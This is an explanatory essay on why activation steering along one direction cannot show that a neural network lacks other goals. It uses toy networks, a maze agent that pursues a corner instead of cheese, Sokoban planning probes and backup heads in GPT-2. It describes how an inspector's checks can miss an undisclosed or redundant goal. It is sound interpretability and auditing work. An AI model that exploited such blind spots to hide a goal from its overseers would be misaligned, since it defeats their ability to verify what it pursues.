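# Why steering a network along one direction does not show that it has no other goals

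## What a steering result shows, and what it leaves open

Activation steering changes what a trained neural network does by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers have used it to make language models more honest or more likely to refuse requests. Many also treat it as evidence about what a network represents. For example, if adding a pattern to the internal numbers makes an agent generous, the pattern seems to represent generosity.

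That evidence matters most when somebody has to judge from a network's internals what it will pursue. Suppose a developer shows an inspector a direction in an agent's network, meaning a fixed pattern across many of its internal numbers, that appears to stand for cooperating with other players. The agent cooperates in game after game when he pushes it along the direction, and defects when he pushes it the other way. He concludes that he has found the agent's goal. (A goal here is only an internal quantity that tilts the network's choices toward some outcome, and implies no experience or intention.) The demonstration does show a causal effect, since only the edit differed between runs. But the network may also contain the same goal somewhere else, or a different goal that was inactive during the demonstration, and the experiment didn't test for either.

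### Finding a direction and editing it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each a block of arithmetic that works on the results of earlier blocks. These intermediate results are called activations. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's starting values and the output of every layer so far. Attention heads, many of which sit side by side in one layer, add information from other tokens. MLP layers, made up of simple units called neurons, transform the numbers at a single token and add the result.

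A direction is one line through the stream's space, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Different layers can use different parts of this space without interfering with each other, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

To find one, researchers run the network on two sets of inputs that differ in the trait of interest, record the activations h at some layer, and subtract the averages:

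v = (mean of h on inputs with the trait) − (mean of h on inputs without it)

Steering adds a multiple of v while the network runs, with the number α setting the strength and the sign:

h′ = h + αv

Directional ablation instead removes whatever h already contains along the direction. Write r for v rescaled to length one, and h·r for the amount of h that lies along r:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

If an activation has just two numbers, h = (3, 4), and v and r are both (1, 0), then steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Both edits leave the 4 unchanged, so anything later in the network that depends only on the second number receives the same input as before. In a real model, the second number corresponds to several thousand numbers.

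Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, ran a demonstration similar to the developer's on Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model. They posed 50 moral dilemmas, prompted the model for altruistic and non-altruistic answers, and took the mean difference in activations at layer 20 of 28. Then they had the steered model play economic games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to a player who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a steering strength of 3.

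Steering in the opposite direction worked much less well. Mild negative steering made the model slightly more selfish, but at strengths beyond −2 its offers rose again in two of the games. When Sun and Zhang built a similar vector for forgiveness, an AI judge rated the steered answers as more forgiving, but the model's moves became less forgiving in several games. A claim that steering changed a model's behaviour is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which behaviour was measured and who measured it.

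Steering also does not work equally well everywhere. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes early optimism about steering that later work dampened. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions and found that steering works on average, but its effects vary from input to input and are unreliable for many behaviours. These failures limit what a developer can demonstrate, but even if steering worked perfectly every time, it would not show that the network has no other goals.

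### One edit, and every other variable

A successful steering demonstration establishes *sufficiency*, meaning that editing this direction is enough to change the behaviour. *Necessity* means that the behaviour does not occur without the direction, and ablation is the natural test for it. *Completeness* is stronger than both. It means that nothing outside the identified parts drives the behaviour on the inputs being considered. Researchers have developed a way to measure completeness for small circuits. The developer in the example needs completeness for his conclusion, but he has offered no such measurement.

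One good steering experiment is enough to prove that some edit to the steered variable v changes the network's choice on the inputs tried. Proving that the network has no other goals would require showing that no internal variable outside v pulls the choice toward something else, on any input the network may meet. More experiments on v don't help to show this, because they all edit the same variable, usually on inputs that the developer picked.

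A similar limit applies to activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into a run without it tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that neither result implies the other, and that both hold only for the kind of prompts the experimenter used.

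A network with 100 separately editable parts has 2 to the power of 100 subsets of parts, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and removing each one could in principle affect the network's behaviour differently. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adopts a strict standard for a method that breaks a network's weights into small components. It requires that, on any given input, every subset containing the important components should be enough to compute the network's output. Checking every such subset would take an intractable number of runs, so the method samples removals, some at random and some through an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination. This is a reasonable approximation to checking them all and gives much better evidence than a demonstration on one direction, but it still tests only a sample of removals on particular inputs.

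*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that a model's behaviour cannot show which steering direction is the real one. Adding a small edit αv to the activations changes the output scores by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix that gives the sensitivity of those scores to the activations. If another vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and v + v₀ steers as well as v. If J has a nontrivial null space, there are infinitely many such vectors.

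Their proof covers only the linear approximation. In experiments on two models and five traits, they added random perpendicular vectors to v and found negligible differences in behaviour. Vectors from two different extraction methods also scored much alike. These comparisons need some care, because two vectors will score alike if neither moves the trait much. But Braun found similar results with seven styles of training prompt, which gave vectors that pointed in different directions and steered about equally well. So steering with v does not by itself show that the unedited network uses v.

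Steering a network also means, strictly speaking, running a different network. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves under its assumptions that a steered state almost surely does not exactly match any state a prompt could produce, though it may still be close to one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses both edits on chat models, treats them as tests of whether a direction is relevant. It does not claim that they establish causal mediation, meaning that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour through that direction.

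### A goal that is silent during the inspection

Two very small networks make the gap concrete. Let the agent's choice depend on a score,

score = 2·h₁ − 5·h₂

and let it cooperate when the score is positive and defect when the score is negative. The disclosed direction is h₁. On every input that the inspector sees, h₂ happens to be 0.

| Situation | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected input, no edit | +1 | 0 | +2 |
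| Inspected input, h₁ steered down | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Inspected input, h₁ deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare context, no edit | +1 | 1 | −3 |

Steering h₁ from +1 to −1 flips the choice every time. Deleting h₁ removes the preference for cooperating, so h₁ is both necessary and sufficient on these inputs. But in a rare context where h₂ equals 1, the unmodified network scores −3 and defects, even though h₁ is still at its cooperative value of +1.

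Stricter testing of h₁ would not have helped. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, requires four results before a proposed circuit is accepted: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples held back from the analysis. The variable h₁ passes all four tests. The simpler replacement is the formula 2·h₁, which predicts the network perfectly and still does so on held-out examples as long as h₂ is 0 in those too. Steering can succeed even in the rare context, where raising h₁ to 3 brings the score back up to +1.

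Even an inspector who knows that h₂ exists can test it and miss its effect. Researchers usually delete a variable by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. On the inspected inputs all three are 0, so the deletion changes nothing and h₂ looks irrelevant. To see the effect, she would have to find an input that activates h₂ or force it to a value it never took in her sample. Forcing it to 1 exposes the −5. In a real network, though, she wouldn't know which of thousands of dimensions to force, and forcing one might produce a reaction that no real input ever causes.

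Random sampling easily misses rare contexts. If h₂ is active on one input in 10,000, then 1,000 randomly drawn inputs have about a 90% chance of missing it. The inspector needs around 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. These figures assume that she draws from the situations the agent will face, but a test suite may not resemble those situations.

The variable h₂ represents an undisclosed goal because it pushes behaviour toward something else and is left out of the demonstration. The example proves that a network can have such a goal and still give a perfect steering result, but it gives no reason to think that any particular network has one.

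### A second copy of the same goal

Now let the output be the larger of two signals,

output = max(a, b)

with a = b = 1. Both signals carry the goal that the developer has disclosed, and a larger output means a stronger pull toward cooperating. He has found a. Raising it to 3 raises the output to 3, so a steers the network. Deleting a leaves max(0, 1) = 1, exactly what it was before. The same holds for b. Only deleting both brings the output down to 0.

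So changing a is enough to change the behaviour, but the behaviour doesn't need a to persist. If the developer removed a as a safeguard, the behaviour would remain. Steering is also asymmetric in this network. Pushing a up increases the output without limit, while pushing it down to −3 still leaves an output of 1. This resembles the altruism results, where steering toward the trait worked far better than steering away from it. A redundant copy is one possible cause of such a pattern. Sun and Zhang suggest another, that selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism.

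Deleting features that seem important sometimes changes a network's behavior very little. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines how GPT-2, an early language model, picks the right name to complete a sentence. It identifies features that respond strongly to particular names, then deletes the top 15 together. The correct name's average lead over the wrong one, measured in logits (the scores a model gives to possible next tokens), falls only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still picks correctly 98.4% of the time. The paper infers that the model has redundant pathways. This is consistent with the result, but the result alone shows only that something outside the 15 features produces most of the lead.

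*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a starker case in a language model with an unusual design. Interfering with a single readable unit changed the predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a unit of information. The paper attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training had spread each feature over many units. It recommends deleting a direction instead, to remove the feature from all the units that carry it at once. This counts in the developer's favour, since an edit to a direction reaches every unit that writes along it and is therefore more thorough than most. But it misses any copy of the feature that lies along another direction or that a later layer writes afresh.

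### Overdetermination

The problem with the max network is an old one in the philosophy of causation. In David Lewis's 1973 theory, an event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that interpretability researchers rely on this idea whenever they delete part of a network and look for a change, and that their method inherits a well-known problem with it. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still break if either rock were taken away, so by this test neither rock was a cause. This is called overdetermination, which means that an effect has several causes, each sufficient by itself.

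In Mueller's version for neural networks, which does not need an exact maximum, two neurons feed a third whose response levels off, so that either input alone nearly saturates it. Suppose, for illustration, that the third neuron follows a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1) with input 6(a + b) − 3. With a = b = 1, its output is 0.9999. Deleting one input lowers the output to 0.95, a change that an analyst with a threshold for "important" effects would discard. Deleting both lowers it to 0.05. A search that deletes one neuron at a time would therefore miss both neurons, although together they produce nearly the whole response.

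A related structure is preemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates it with two assassins, one of whom doesn't shoot because he sees the other pull her trigger. Her shot kills the victim, but if she hadn't fired, his would have. Similarly, a backup component in a network contributes little while another component is working and takes over when that one is gone. Mueller notes that the backup therefore stays hidden until someone deletes the first component. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the backup usually compensates only partly, so deleting the first component still changes the output, but by less than its direct contribution would suggest.

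Mueller reports that, as of 2024, preemption had been documented in language models and redundancy in a broad sense was common, but nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push toward the same output, their effects generally add up, so each can be detected on its own. The max network is therefore an extreme case. Mueller still rejects the argument that missing a few causes is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable, because some kinds of function may be more prone to redundant encoding than others, in which case the missed causes would not be a random sample.

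### Why a copy and an undisclosed goal need different evidence

Copies can be detected by switching components on as well as off, as Mueller recommends, following Heimersheim and Nanda. In the max network, when both signals are set to 0, the output is 0, and restoring either a or b alone returns it to 1. Testing single components this way reveals each copy without a search through combinations.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a general method by treating a network's wiring as a set of logic gates. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, so one branch can reproduce the network's behaviour, but a complete account needs all the branches. The method combines deletion and restoration because deletion alone cannot recover every branch of an OR gate, and restoration alone cannot recover every input of an AND gate, where all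 inputs must be present. In the experiments, the OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

All of this assumes that the inspector knows which behaviour she is tracing, because she needs one run in which it occurs and one in which it does not. The developer has supplied both runs for the disclosed goal, but nobody has supplied them for an undisclosed one. If she goes back to the cooperation score and patches h₂ between any two of the inputs she inspected, the patch changes nothing, because h₂ is 0 on both.

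Extracting directions has the same limit, because a mean difference can only reveal a contrast that someone thought to write down. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight language models using an inventory of 53 traits, reports that recovering certain safety-sensitive behaviours required methods outside the standard contrastive procedure. Evidence about an undisclosed goal has to come from situations where the goal is active, or from methods that do not require naming it in advance.

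Finding a copy is therefore poor evidence for an undisclosed goal, since a network can store its only goal in ten places or store a second goal in just one. A surviving copy does prove that the developer's account of the network was incomplete and that an unidentified part could drive behaviour, but it doesn't show what goal that part serves. A single network can have both an additional goal and unidentified parts. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) redirected an agent by editing one activation out of 32,768. They found that the agent pursued more than one goal depending on the maze, and that some of the machinery behind the goal they had edited was still unidentified.

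## A maze-solving network whose goal could be moved but not fully found

The agent in that study is a simulated mouse that walks through a maze to reach a piece of cheese. Its network has 3.5 million parameters in 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The network receives a picture of the whole maze and chooses whether the mouse moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. It is much smaller than a current language model, but claims about its goals are easy to check because anyone can see where the mouse is heading.

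### Two goals that agreed during training

Mini and colleagues did not train the mouse themselves. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had trained it to study a failure in which an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization has two parts. The agent earns little reward in the new setting, and its path τ is more probable for an agent that optimises some reward than for an arbitrary policy:

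p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The second part excludes agents that just get stuck or wander about.

In the simplest version of the experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, so seeking the cheese and seeking the corner earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Widening the region where the cheese could appear during training made the mouse more likely to find it in other places, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another game, placing the reward at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the maze task with the cheese in the top-left corner and credits the underlying idea to Hubinger.

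Mini and colleagues chose a network from the middle of this range, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. When the cheese is outside that region, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes walks past it toward the corner. To find out whether the choice was random, they ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes. They kept 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the maze had a decision square, a fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate.

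The researchers then used logistic regression, which turns a few measurements into a probability, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They used three measurements: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese. Most of the improvement came from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Removing that measurement lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. So the mouse seems to go for cheese mainly when it is near the corner where cheese was placed during training.

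Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. One could also describe its behaviour as a single rule with an exception, and the regression can't distinguish the two descriptions. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither target, so even a list of two goals doesn't fully describe its behaviour. But an observer who watched a few of the runs would usually see the mouse reach the cheese, and could easily conclude that it sought only cheese.

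### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, 32,768 activations are arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16, called channels. Each channel works as a coarse map of the screen. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye with the cheese in different places and found 11 whose positive values followed the cheese.

Mini and colleagues next tested whether these channels affect the mouse's choice by carrying the position of the cheese. If they do, replacing their values with those from a second maze should have little effect on the choice, provided the cheese is in the same place in both. They made this substitution in 200 mazes. The most probable action at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese positions matched and in 40% when they differed.

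The gap shows that the channels pass on where the cheese is. The 11% suggests that they also carry something else. The 60% of cases where changing the cheese position had no effect are harder to interpret. The mouse may have been going to the corner anyway, or both positions may have required the same turn. But the other 117 channels, which still came from the original maze with the cheese in its original place, may also have outweighed the 11.

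A control experiment in the appendix gave less clear results. It measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Substituting values in the cheese channels changed the probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese positions matched and by 1.26% when the second maze was random. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. As expected, the position of the cheese made little difference to the control channels' effect. But even with matching positions, the cheese channels had a larger effect than the controls in either condition. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker support than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suspect they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's actions.

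### Moving the goal by hand

In the best-known experiment, the researchers changed only one activation, in channel 55, setting it to +5.5. The mouse often walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation, even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers had chosen the value by hand on one maze, and the edit required no retraining.

To measure how well this worked, they calculated the probability of each correct step on the shortest path to a target and took the geometric mean:

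P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Suppose a path has four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The chance of walking it without a mistake is about 7%, while P is 0.52. P lets researchers compare long and short paths, but it is not the proportion of trips that succeed.

They removed the cheese from each maze, aimed the edit at every open square in turn, and averaged P over the squares. For comparison, they also placed real cheese on each square without editing the network. The results on 13×13 mazes were as follows.

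| What attracts the mouse | Average path probability |
|---|---|
| One activation in channel 55, set to +5.5 | 0.647 |
| One activation in each of the 11 channels, set to +1.0 | 0.695 |
| Real cheese on the target square | Higher, but shown only as a heatmap |

The difference between the first two rows compounds over many steps. On a 20-step path with the same probability at every step, raising that probability from 0.647 to 0.695 makes a flawless trip about four times as likely. The actual averages mix easy and hard squares, so this only illustrates the scale. Mini and colleagues give no average for real cheese in the main text or the appendices, so readers can't calculate from the paper how much of the real cheese's effect the edits failed to reproduce.

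They infer from the shortfall that the network has more cheese-seeking mechanisms than the ones they found. The comparison gives the edit a standard to meet, which an ordinary steering demonstration lacks. If cheese influenced the mouse only through the 11 channels, then recreating its full effect on those channels should attract the mouse as strongly as cheese does. When an edit falls short, either other parts of the network carry some of the effect, or the edit did not fully recreate cheese's effect on the channels it changed.

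### Missing circuits or an unnatural edit?

The edits left out part of the effect of real cheese, which changes the pattern across a whole channel. Each edit set one cell and left the others at the values they have in a maze without cheese. The channel's grid is also coarser than the maze, with 256 cells for the 625 squares of the full game grid, or about two and a half squares per cell. Neighbouring squares can lie in different corridors, so an edit that is slightly off could send the mouse a completely different way. The relative strength of several cells may encode the position of real cheese more precisely.

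*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that adding a multiple of a fixed vector works when the network represents the concept along a straight line. The network probably doesn't represent the cheese's position that way. Averaging the patterns for cheese on the left and cheese on the right gives a pattern with two weak patches, which the network may not treat as cheese in the middle.

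Mini and colleagues compared changing several channels with changing channel 55 alone, adjusting the strength of each edit to get the best results. Changing several channels worked better, even when the edit to channel 55 was much stronger. The other channels therefore carried something that a stronger edit to channel 55 could not supply. This is good evidence of redundancy among the 11 channels, though it doesn't show that there are more outside them.

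The network also tolerates crude edits surprisingly well. Turner, who supervised the project, reports in a separate post that the network still behaved roughly reasonably when he added a steering vector multiplied by ten, although multiplying it by twenty ruined the behaviour. He asks why activations so far from the usual ones don't break the computation. But a network can keep working under an unnatural edit and still respond to it more weakly than to the real change it imitates.

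Two further experiments would separate the explanations better. The first would copy all 11 channels from a run with real cheese on the target square into a run without cheese. Each channel would then have values it takes naturally, and only their combination with the other 117 channels would be new. If the mouse still headed for the target less reliably than with real cheese, missing mechanisms would become the more likely explanation. The second experiment would leave real cheese in the maze and fill the 11 channels with values from a run without cheese. If the mouse still found the cheese, it would have to be getting the cheese's position from outside those channels. The substitution test at the fork comes close to both experiments, but it measured only whether the most probable action changed. Mini and colleagues do not report path probabilities for either experiment.

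*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up on the same network, examines the last convolutional layer, where many channels correspond to simple instructions such as "go up" or "go right". When the author set the 16 channels that seemed most important to zero, the action probabilities changed considerably, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. This was a single example, and the author warns that zero is an unnatural value for some channels, one of which normally ranges from about 20 to 55. Even so, the result suggests that the network spreads the relevant information widely. Further cheese-seeking mechanisms seem likely, but the comparison with real cheese doesn't prove that they exist, because the edits it used were both unnatural and incomplete.

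### Two vectors that each work one way

Mini and colleagues also built steering vectors that cover the whole layer, including parts that nobody has identified. To make a cheese vector, they recorded the activations with the mouse at the start of a maze, once with the cheese and once without it, and took the difference. Subtracting this vector throughout the maze made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the fork, but adding it had no effect.

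They made the top-right vector by opening a path to the extreme corner of a maze and subtracting the activations for the original layout from those for the new one. This vector reversed the earlier pattern, since adding it drew the mouse to the corner but subtracting it did not make the mouse any less likely to go there. Turner writes that he does not know why subtracting it failed.

Subtracting the cheese vector probably removes the information that there is cheese at a particular place. Doing so often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position. This would also explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the network already has that information when the cheese is visible. If this is right, the name "cheese vector" would mislead an inspector, because the vector changes the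 network's information about the maze and not how strongly the network favours cheese. The explanation is incomplete, because in a few mazes subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese lead to different behaviour.

The top-right vector behaves like one signal in the previous section's max network, so its results could come from a redundant corner-seeking circuit. The cheese vector's results could come from a network that needs both signals, output = min(a, b). With a = b = 1, lowering a to 0 lowers the output to 0, but raising a to 3 leaves the output at 1. These are only the simplest networks that fit the results. A signal that has already reached its maximum effect would also fit the cheese results, and nobody has traced either circuit.

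The vectors do not seem to be peculiar to one network. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze-solving networks with cheese regions of different sizes, and Turner found that the cheese vector worked in essentially all of those that ever went out of their way for cheese. He and his colleagues also got both effects when they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time.

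### What the one-activation edit would have hidden

An inspector who saw only successful edits to channel 55 would learn that changing one number can redirect the mouse. She would not learn that ten other channels also track the cheese, that editing all 11 together affects the mouse less than moving the real cheese does, or that the mouse also seeks the corner.

The researchers found the other channels by looking through the whole layer, and they inferred further mechanisms by comparing the effects of their edits with those of real cheese. They could see the corner goal in the mouse's behaviour because they used mazes where the two goals led in different directions. If the cheese had stayed in its training region, the mouse would have gone to the top right whichever goal it was following. Similarly, the variable h₂ in the earlier example had no visible effect until an input activated it.

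The failed edits did contain a clue that the network had another goal. The mouse became harder to redirect as the target moved away from the route between the starting point and the top-right corner, and when an edit failed, the mouse tended to go to that corner. An inspector who asked for the failures as well as the successes would have seen this pattern and might have asked why. Deleting the disclosed goal would also have helped, because a mouse that ignores the cheese generally heads for the top right.

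She could still have had trouble finding the second goal inside the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes a late channel, number 121, that pushes the mouse upward. When the cheese is in its training region, a high value almost always means the path to the cheese leads up. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes where the value was high at the fork, but usually missed the cheese. In a test of 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting the channel to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

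So the same channel helps the mouse reach the cheese in one setting and leads it away in another. The author guesses that the network first learned to go to the corner and then adapted this behaviour to find cheese, and that training ended before the old goal had disappeared. If so, the network uses many of the same components for both goals, and someone looking for a separate "corner part" might not find one.

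### Steering plans in Sokoban

More recent research on game-playing agents has focused on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. These researchers study a network that keeps an internal state between moves and runs its three layers three times before each move. They have mostly steered its plan (the route it has computed for the boxes) rather than its goal of solving the level.

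*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from the activations, and edited the activations along the directions the probes had learned. Only the edits based on the probe for the boxes' direction strongly affected the agent's moves. The researchers could hold the agent to one of two equally good plans for as long as they kept intervening. But if they imposed a worse plan and then stopped, the agent usually computed a better one and followed it, so the edits had not changed whatever makes the network favour good plans.

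Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for every square, the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it. They could recover this about equally well from all three layers. They then used the probes to make the agent form and carry out plans they had chosen. They tested whether the agent represents plans, improves them and acts on them, but not whether anything besides the plan influences its moves, so their procedure does not test completeness.

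In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of a similar network. They found that 59 represent the paths of the boxes and the agent. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information, such as the next move or the position of the targets, and 21 of them have no clear interpretation. Across 10,000 moves, the researchers measured how often an edit made the agent take a different action that they had chosen.

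| Edited channels | What the channels represent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled next action | The next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Grid next action | The next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box movement | The future path of each box | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | The agent's own future path | 53.2% |

Steering worked best on the channels that contain the least information about the agent's aims. The pooled channels feed directly into the final decision, so editing them changes the move however the network chose it. The path channels contain more information about where the agent is going, but edits to them succeed less often. A success rate of 99.7% is therefore not evidence that the researchers have found a goal or a plan.

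Taufeeque and colleagues also ran a partial test of completeness by erasing what channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with a 41.3% reduction from erasing a random 37 of the path channels. They conclude that long-term planning takes place primarily in the path channels, though the other channels contributed too. The test covers only stored information, since every channel could still compute new values from the current board.

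Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the activations in the path channels don't encode a route's length, even though the trained agent generally takes shorter routes. During training, the agent lost a small amount of reward with each step. The preference for shorter routes comes from the weights that extend them. The network extends possible routes a few squares at a time, from the boxes and from the targets, and the shorter one usually connects first and suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Someone who understood every path channel could read off the agent's chosen route, but would find no direction there that stands for "short".

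## Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Mini and colleagues suspected that the maze network had cheese-seeking mechanisms they had missed, but they never located any. Researchers have located backup components in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model solves one small grammatical task. When they removed the three components that seemed to perform the final step, the model's performance barely dropped. They then identified eight other components that help compensate for the removal.

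### How the model picks the right name

The task is to continue sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, because John is giving the drink. Wang and colleagues call this indirect object identification (IOI). They built test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit margin, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to giving the correct name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of the sentences.

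GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues assign 26 of them to a circuit, the part of the network responsible for the task. Some early heads in the circuit detect that "John" has already appeared. Later heads carry this information to the last word of the prompt, where it turns attention away from John. Three *name-mover heads* then attend mainly to Mary, the only name left, and copy that name to the output, which raises its logit.

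To check that these three heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, called negative name movers, instead lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

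"Interpretability in the Wild" found the name movers with path patching. This technique replaces one head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct route from that head to the logits. All the other heads keep their original outputs, so path patching measures how much a head contributes directly, without any response from the rest of the network.

### Removing the name movers

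Removing the heads outright does let the network react. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages, and the margin fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching in the damaged model and found other heads now pushing the output toward the correct name. They called eight of these *backup name movers*. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, while the rest attend to both names or mainly to the wrong one. The number is partly arbitrary, because they kept only heads that had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another group.

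Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using a single sentence template and setting the heads' outputs to zero. The margin on their sentences was 2.57 in the intact model, and it fell as follows.

| Heads removed | Separate effects, summed | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

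Removing either group alone reduces the margin only slightly because the other group is still there. Removing both reduces it 1.9 times as much as the separate effects would predict. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that the eleven together account for about a quarter of the margin, when they account for about half. With all eleven removed, the other half of the margin remains, and the model still picks the right name 71% of the time.

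Gong and colleagues attribute the small loss from removing the name movers to the eight backup heads. Their measurements of how much each group of heads contributes directly to the margin suggest that the backups only partly explain why the loss is small.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

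The backups' contribution rises by 1.11, but the other 133 heads' contribution rises by 1.16. Much of that second increase probably comes from the negative name movers. These heads suppress a name that the model is already predicting, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. Wang and colleagues saw one of them switch to supporting the correct name after the knockout. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of these negative heads, found that they and the backups compensate through different mechanisms, and *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) observed both responses in Pythia-410M.

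Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the contribution of a compensating, or "backup", component rises in proportion to the loss of the signal it responds to. On their account, the connection that produces this response is already at work in the intact model, so the component does not stay off until something fails. Of the ten heads in the IOI circuit that they could test, seven responded linearly, and all seven contributed more as the signal weakened.

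When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backups' output grew almost exactly linearly, by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. This suggests that the backups probably respond to how much of the answer earlier heads have already written, rather than detecting damage. Removing the name movers pushes that amount to an extreme.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

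Wang and colleagues doubted their account of the circuit because of the backup heads, so they wrote three criteria for judging it. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average margin when the circuit's heads work normally and averages replace the outputs of all other heads.

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that this gap is small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

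The gap for the 26-head circuit was 0.46, meaning the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's margin. But a simpler circuit without the backups and the negative heads had a gap of only about 0.1, so leaving out the backups does no harm on this measure.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same parts are missing from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

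|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

where C ∖ K means the circuit without K. In the earlier max(a, b) network, a circuit containing only a is perfectly faithful, because its output is 1, the same as the full network's. Removing a from both leaves 0 on one side and 1 on the other, and this gap reveals the missing copy.

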